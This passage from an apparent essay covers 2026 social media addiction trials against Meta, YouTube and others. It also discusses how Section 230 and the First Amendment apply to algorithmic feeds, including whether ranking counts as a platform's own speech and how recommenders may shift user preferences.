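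Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a responsibly built streaming platform and not a social media site. At the trial, Google produced figures showing that Kaley had watched YouTube's endless feed of short videos an average of one minute a day.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the content she saw there (Telegraph India, *US judge denies Meta, YouTube bid for new trial*). A Meta spokesperson said the case was an attempt to get around the First Amendment's free speech protections and Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Both companies appealed in July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction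 verdict*), and no ruling has been reported.

No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. In the next case, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and the plaintiff then dropped the claims against Meta (The Straits Times, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms*, 2026). The case after that combined the claims of two teenagers. Meta settled with the second during jury selection in late October (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026), and Snap settled with both on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

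The states' case against Meta, which went to trial in Oakland in August 2026, also ended in a settlement. The states alleged that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children and had hidden this from the public. About a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The Straits Times gives a later total of more than $18 billion and 52 attorneys general. So the jury never decided whether Meta had acted deliberately, and a company may settle for reasons that have little to do with guilt. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that amount very unlikely.

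A claim about preference shifts would be hard to fit into this kind of trial. An endless feed of one series has the same design as an endless feed of varied clips, including the scrolling and autoplay. The series narrows tastes through its content, and the Los Angeles jurors could not consider the content of Kaley's videos.

### Whether a ranking is the platform's own speech

Judges keep content out of these trials because of Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. The law doesn't cover the platform's own speech, which the First Amendment protects. If ranking is the platform's own expression, the platform can invoke the First Amendment but may lose Section 230. If it only passes on what others say, it keeps Section 230 but has a weaker claim to free speech.

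In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But the Court left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that an algorithm that just shows people what it predicts they will like might have less First Amendment protection than one that carries out human decisions about content.

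Lower courts have since disagreed about what this means for Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of it. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect it. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* contrasts *Anderson* with *M.P. v. Meta*, in which the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result. The complaint alleged that Facebook's recommendations had radicalised a man who later committed a mass shooting. The court accepted that Facebook directs racist content to "likely receptive users" for profit, but held that automating editorial decisions doesn't remove Section 230's protection.

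*M.P. v. Meta* comes closer to a preference shift than any of the addiction cases, because the complaint was about what the recommendations had led a man to want. The court didn't have to decide whether Facebook had changed him or had found someone who was already receptive. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a claimant could sue over a shift that was only a by-product, because the ranking that caused it was the platform's own act. Section 230 would probably block the claim under the Fourth Circuit's approach, even if the platform had intended the shift.

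In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, so Meta must wait for a final judgment before it can appeal (Hamit (2026), in *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services of every size will now have to fight long and expensive lawsuits over their users' speech. A small forum may not be able to afford such lawsuits, though Meta can.

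The same month, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that requires parental consent before platforms show minors "addictive" personalised feeds. Meta, Google and TikTok had argued that the law restricts their speech. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, Davila replied that such a feed is like "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" and doesn't express the platform's views. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, Masnick (2026) complains that a platform's decision to remove a post is now protected speech but its decision to recommend one isn't. The complaint is reasonable, because putting a post first can be as much an editorial judgement as taking it down. Masnick also points out that the law's definition of an addictive feed covers almost any personalised recommendation.

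The mirror is a poor comparison for a recommender that shifts preferences. In the second version of the two-taste example, a user who has seen the series for ten days will most likely have a narrow taste. A feed that keeps showing the series reflects that taste, but the user has it only because of the feed. Users' interests also don't determine how the platform weighs their reactions. People at X chose to cut the weight of a reply, and X can be responsible for the effects of that choice on users whether or not the new weight expresses an opinion.
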